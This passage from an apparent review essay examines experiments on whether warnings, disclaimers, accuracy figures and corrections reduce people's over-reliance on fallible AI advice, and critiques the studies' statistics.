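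The simulated AI was right about 50 of the 60 samples and wrong about the ten with one particular mix of cells, which in Experiment 1 was 40% dark and 60% light. People who looked carefully could usually see the mistake. None of these ten samples came up in the first ten trials, because Vicente and Matute did not want people to form a bad first impression of the AI.

### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

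Experiment 1 had 175 university students. Before they started sorting, one group read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong". Another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. (The true error rate was 16.7%, which the researchers rounded.)

| | "20% wrong" (64 students) | "80% correct" (52) | No information (59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on the misjudged kind of sample, AI on | 13% | 20% | 29% |
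| Errors on the same kind of sample, AI off | 7% | 13% | 19% |
| Average estimate of the AI's error rate | 27% | 35% | 22% |

Vicente and Matute split the samples of this kind into three blocks of five, two with the AI on and one with it off. No two groups differed significantly in the first or third block. In the second, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group (p = 0.022). The "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from the uninformed group (p = 0.26) or the "20% wrong" group (p > 0.99).

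The gap appeared in the second block because the uninformed students made more errors than before, while the other two groups made about as many. The uninformed students seem to have relied on the AI more as they went along.

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors protects people better than stressing accuracy, but their direct comparison of the two messages doesn't support this. Only the message stressing errors did significantly better than no information, which doesn't show that it did better than the other message. Their tests also used a strict correction for all 36 possible pairings of groups and blocks. Without it, the "80% correct" group's advantage over the uninformed group would have a p-value of about 0.015, and the difference between the two messages would have one of about 0.42. Uncorrected values overstate the evidence, but these suggest that both messages may have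 helped.

Earlier research is mixed on whether the wording of an accuracy figure matters. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Kim and Song (2023), in which people who read about a system's accuracy accepted less of its advice, whether the figure was given as a 20% error rate or 80% accuracy. Vicente and Matute also cite Lacson and colleagues (2005), who found that the wording did matter when people searched for a letter among other letters.

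### Why the most misled group gave the best estimate

At the end of Experiment 1, students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The uninformed group's average estimate, 22%, was closest to the actual rate, even though this group had followed wrong advice most often.

Averaging across students explains much of this. The uninformed students' error rates on the misjudged samples had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. If every student had been equally likely to err on each sample, the standard deviation would have been about 14 points. Some students must have followed the AI nearly every time and many others hardly ever, so the group's average estimate came largely from students the AI had not misled. In Experiment 3, people who followed more of the wrong advice tended to think the AI was more accurate (a correlation of 0.37).

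Failing to notice errors may even have made the uninformed group's estimate more accurate. All three groups' estimates were too high, and a student who mistakes wrong advice for right counts fewer errors, which lowers the estimate and brings it closer to the truth.

The "80% correct" group put the error rate at 35% on average, which is odd because the figure they had read implied 20%. Some students may have entered the accuracy figure instead of the error rate. If nine of the 52 had answered 80% and the rest had averaged 25%, the group's average would have been about 35%, with roughly the spread that Vicente and Matute report.

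Besides, students gave their estimates only after they had finished sorting, and an overall rate would not have told them which samples to doubt.

### A general warning, and errors that outlast the AI

Experiments 2 and 3 replaced the figures with a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The comparison group read only the sentence before the warning, which said that such systems can help to reduce human error. The AI now misjudged samples that were 60% dark and 40% light. Experiment 2 had 198 adults recruited online. Experiment 3 had 243 and added a group who read the warning but sorted every sample without the AI.

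| Errors on the misjudged kind of sample | Warned | Not warned | Warned, never had the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, AI on | 17% | 30% | – |
| Experiment 2, AI off | 14% | 28% | – |
| Experiment 3, AI on | 32% | 35% | 4% |
| Experiment 3, AI off | 15% | 24% | 6% |

In Experiment 2, people who were warned made significantly fewer errors overall (p = 0.005), and the benefit showed no sign of fading from block to block. They were also more likely to report noticing mistakes by the AI (93% compared with 82%), although the warning itself may have encouraged them to say so.

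In Experiment 3, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Both groups with the AI did far worse on these samples than the group without it. Across all 60 samples, people made errors about 3% of the time without the AI and about 6% with it. The AI did help with the 40% dark samples, which people found harder. On those, people made errors 13% of the time without the AI and between 3% and 5% with it.

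People who had used the AI kept making its mistake after the researchers switched the AI off. They may have absorbed its rule for borderline samples. Vicente and Matute cite a hospital case in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions, apparently without meaning to. For a learner, this carry-over could matter more than the original error, because exams usually take place without the assistant.

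Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced this copying in Experiment 3. Once the AI was off, unwarned people made significantly more errors than people who had never had it (p = 0.001), and warned people did not (p = 0.49). But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. The warned group's error rate of 15% was halfway between the 6% of people who had never had the AI and the 24% of unwarned people, so the data are no better evidence that the warning removed the effect than that it did nothing.

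Combining Experiments 2 and 3 gives a clearer estimate. Based on the published averages, the warning lowered errors by about 9 percentage points while the AI was on (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 16) and by about 12 points afterwards (roughly 5 to 18). The warning probably reduces copying, but many warned people still copied the AI.

The warning had less effect on unfamiliar cases. The 25 samples people sorted without the AI included five with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In Experiment 2, warned people sorted 59% of these in line with the AI's error and unwarned people sorted 66%, but the difference was not significant. The figures in Experiment 1 made no significant difference to how people sorted such samples either.

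Warned people did not make noticeably more mistakes on the samples where the AI was right. This is only weak evidence that warnings don't make people rely too little on the AI, because the task was so easy that someone who ignored the AI completely would still have sorted nearly all of those samples correctly.

### Telling people to distrust each piece of advice

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) used harder tasks and a stronger message. Their 131 participants, in Germany and online, judged 216 images twice, first alone and then, in a later session, with advice from a simulated AI. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out from examples. Others decided whether pictures of faces and objects were real photographs or AI-generated. Peters and Scharlau ran each task once in a laboratory and once online, for a total of four experiments.

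The AI was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks, before returning to 90%. One group read that the AI was very good, might make some errors, and was worth using. The other group read the same information, plus advice to stay cautious, trust their intuition about possible errors, and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. Both groups read that the AI might make errors, so the experiments compared a strong warning with a mild one.

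Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′, which here shows how well people told real images from fake ones. It is a fairer measure than the number of fakes a person caught, because someone who called every image fake would catch them all but have a d′ of 0.

On average, d′ rose from 0.95 without advice to 1.83 with it. It rose by 0.85 in the cautioned group and 0.89 in the other group, a negligible difference. Only the laboratory version of the shapes task showed a benefit from the caution. In the online version, the cautioned group improved less. With about sixteen people per group in each experiment, one favorable result in four could easily occur by chance.

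The two groups also switched to the AI's answers at nearly the same rates. When people had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, the cautioned group switched to the AI's answer 34.3% of the time and the other group 34.8%. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, the figures were 74.4% and 74.1%. People had given their initial answers at least a day earlier, so some of these switches must reflect inconsistency rather than the AI's influence, but that applies to both groups. The cautioned group ended up with 79.2% of the images right and the other group with 79.4%.

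Peters and Scharlau found that the cautioned group gained slightly less from correct advice, though the difference was too small to matter much in practice. The caution did not clearly reduce the harm from wrong advice.

People noticed when the AI got worse. Their trust fell and their distrust rose, and neither had recovered by the end. Yet they did as well after the period of worse advice as before it. They seem to have gone back to using the advice while saying they trusted it less.

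### Disclaimers on medical advice

In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, read fifteen short chatbot conversations about chest pain, rashes, headaches with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child's fever. The researchers judged ten of the chatbot's answers accurate and five inaccurate, without having a clinician check them. Seven of the answers included a disclaimer, such as "this advice is not a substitute for a professional medical opinion".

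The disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Among answers with a disclaimer, the share who would do so ranged from 50% for an accurate answer about a rash to 89% for one that called heartburn "never dangerous". Answers without a disclaimer reached almost the same maximum. (The paper gives their minimum as 40.9%, which is probably a misprint. It also reports that no more than 20.9% were neutral about any of these answers and no more than 15.7% disagreed, so at least 63% must have agreed each time.)

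This is a poor test of disclaimers because six of the seven answers with a disclaimer were accurate, compared with four of the eight without one. People presumably want a second opinion most when the advice looks wrong, so even an effective disclaimer could have appeared to have no effect. Everyone also read the conversations in the same order, the wording of the disclaimers varied, and people reported only what they would do.

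Participants in the study tended to rate the chatbot as confident even when its wording was tentative, as in "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration". About 36% thought that answer was accurate, although the researchers had classed it as wrong. Readers may not take a mild "probably" as a warning.

### ChatGPT's own disclaimer after a misleading article

ChatGPT's standard disclaimer reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested it on 603 American adults in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. They used ChatGPT's output to put together a one-sided article in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Most participants read this article, while a control group read about a retiring radio host. Everyone then rated their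 agreement with a set of statements, including one that these tax cuts would benefit all of society.

The article clearly influenced its readers, whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or a human author. Adding the disclaimer after the article changed neither their agreement with its claims (p = 0.64) nor their trust in AI-generated information (p = 0.11). Spearing and colleagues found moderate evidence that the disclaimer had no effect on agreement, since the data fitted that hypothesis nearly six times as well as the alternative.

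Another group read a longer warning before the article that AI systems absorb human biases and sometimes produce false claims. This group trusted AI-generated information less, but the article influenced them just as much. Spearing and colleagues suggest that even suspicious readers may not have known enough economics to find the flaws.

A second experiment, with 620 people, used an article full of invented experts and statistics. After reading it, one group read the main criticisms of the theory and was told that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading. This correction reduced the article's influence (p = 0.008). A general warning before the article had a smaller effect that was not significant (p = 0.07), but the two effects did not differ significantly. People who received both were no longer measurably more favorable to the theory than people who had read a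 neutral text.

The correction identified specific errors, so it is closer to ground-truth feedback than to a disclaimer. Someone must check the claims before such a correction can be given.

### Revealing how good an adviser is

In the 1950s American game show *To Tell the Truth*, three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and two of them were lying. For *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave 545 American adults five transcripts from the show and asked them to pick out the honest contestant in each. Participants then saw a guess from an AI system, GPT-4, and could keep their own answer or switch. The researchers selected the transcripts so that the AI system was right about one, two or three of each participant's five. Half of the participants learned the system's accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

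| Adviser's accuracy | Did participants know it? | Answers switched | Right before advice | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| 20% | Yes | 14% | 25% | 25% |
| 40% | No | 24% | 40% | 38% |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | 42% | 44% |
| 60% | No | 25% | 38% | 48% |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | 36% | 46% |

The switching figures are shares of all answers, including those where the person and the adviser already agreed, so they are lower than switch fractions. The figures for accuracy before advice come from subtracting the published changes, so rounding could put them off by a point.

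Participants who did not know their adviser's accuracy switched to its answer about equally often whether that accuracy was high or low. Those who knew switched significantly less often when the accuracy was 20% or 40%, but not when it was 60%. Bhattacharya and colleagues think this is because participants expected the AI to be right about three transcripts in five on average, so 60% matched their expectations and the lower figures were disappointing.

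With the worst adviser, accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points among uninformed people and did not fall among informed people. Both groups finished with almost the same accuracy because the informed group happened to start lower. Comparing each group with its own starting point is reasonable, but people who start with fewer right answers have fewer to lose, so the true benefit of being informed may be smaller than 5 points.

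People who knew an adviser's accuracy still used the figure badly. An adviser that is right 20% of the time does worse than random guessing among three contestants, but informed people still switched to its answer on 14% of the transcripts. Copying the 60% adviser every time would have got 60% right, but informed people got only 46%. Their confidence in their own guesses averaged about 60%, although fewer than four in ten were correct, so even the 60% adviser can't have seemed more accurate to them than they were themselves. Knowing an assistant's accuracy helps people decide whom to believe only if they also have a realistic idea of their own accuracy.

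### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict between these results may be due to chance. While the AI was on, the same warning lowered errors by about 13 points in Vicente and Matute's Experiment 2 and by 3 points in Experiment 3. With groups of 80 to 100 people, two experiments can easily differ that much even when the true effect is the same in both.

Specific information does not always work better than a general warning. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, the general warning in Experiment 2 lowered errors about as much as the 20% figure had in Experiment 1, so the number may have added little. In the lie-detection experiment, the number mattered when it contradicted what people expected, which a general warning can't do. The correction in the economics experiment was more specific still, because it concerned the article people had just read. None of these studies tested anything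 between an overall error rate and a correction, such as telling Vicente and Matute's participants that the AI misjudged samples with slightly more dark cells than light.

General warnings can also mislead. Vicente and Matute cite work by Gaba and colleagues (2024), in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

How easily people can check the advice seems to matter more. Anyone who took a second look at a tissue sample could usually see that the AI was wrong. Readers of the economics article couldn't check the advice this way, and in Peters and Scharlau's tasks, people working alone were right only about two thirds of the time. This would explain why warnings did little in those two studies. It doesn't explain the lie-detection results, since people there were hardly better than chance at finding the honest contestant. But once they learned that their adviser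 was poor, they could benefit by ignoring it, without having to check anything.

Peters and Scharlau suggest that their caution may have failed because people read it only once, before they started. They contrast it with the disclaimers in the database course, which appeared after every reply, though the evidence that those disclaimers helped was inconclusive. Vicente and Matute's participants also saw a warning only once, and in Experiment 2 its effect lasted to the end. Todkar (2026) suggests in *The Transparency Trap* that people may tune out a warning they see constantly, but bases this on a small survey that did not test the idea. None of these studies compared a single warning with a repeated one.

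A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is whether the people or the AI were more accurate to begin with. The same factor decided whether general wariness helped in the made-up statistics class. Vicente and Matute's participants would have done better alone, since in Experiment 3 they got about 97% of the samples right unaided, compared with the AI's 83%. In Peters and Scharlau's experiments, the AI was right about 80% of the time and the participants about 67%, so a warning that made them ignore the AI would have left them worse off.
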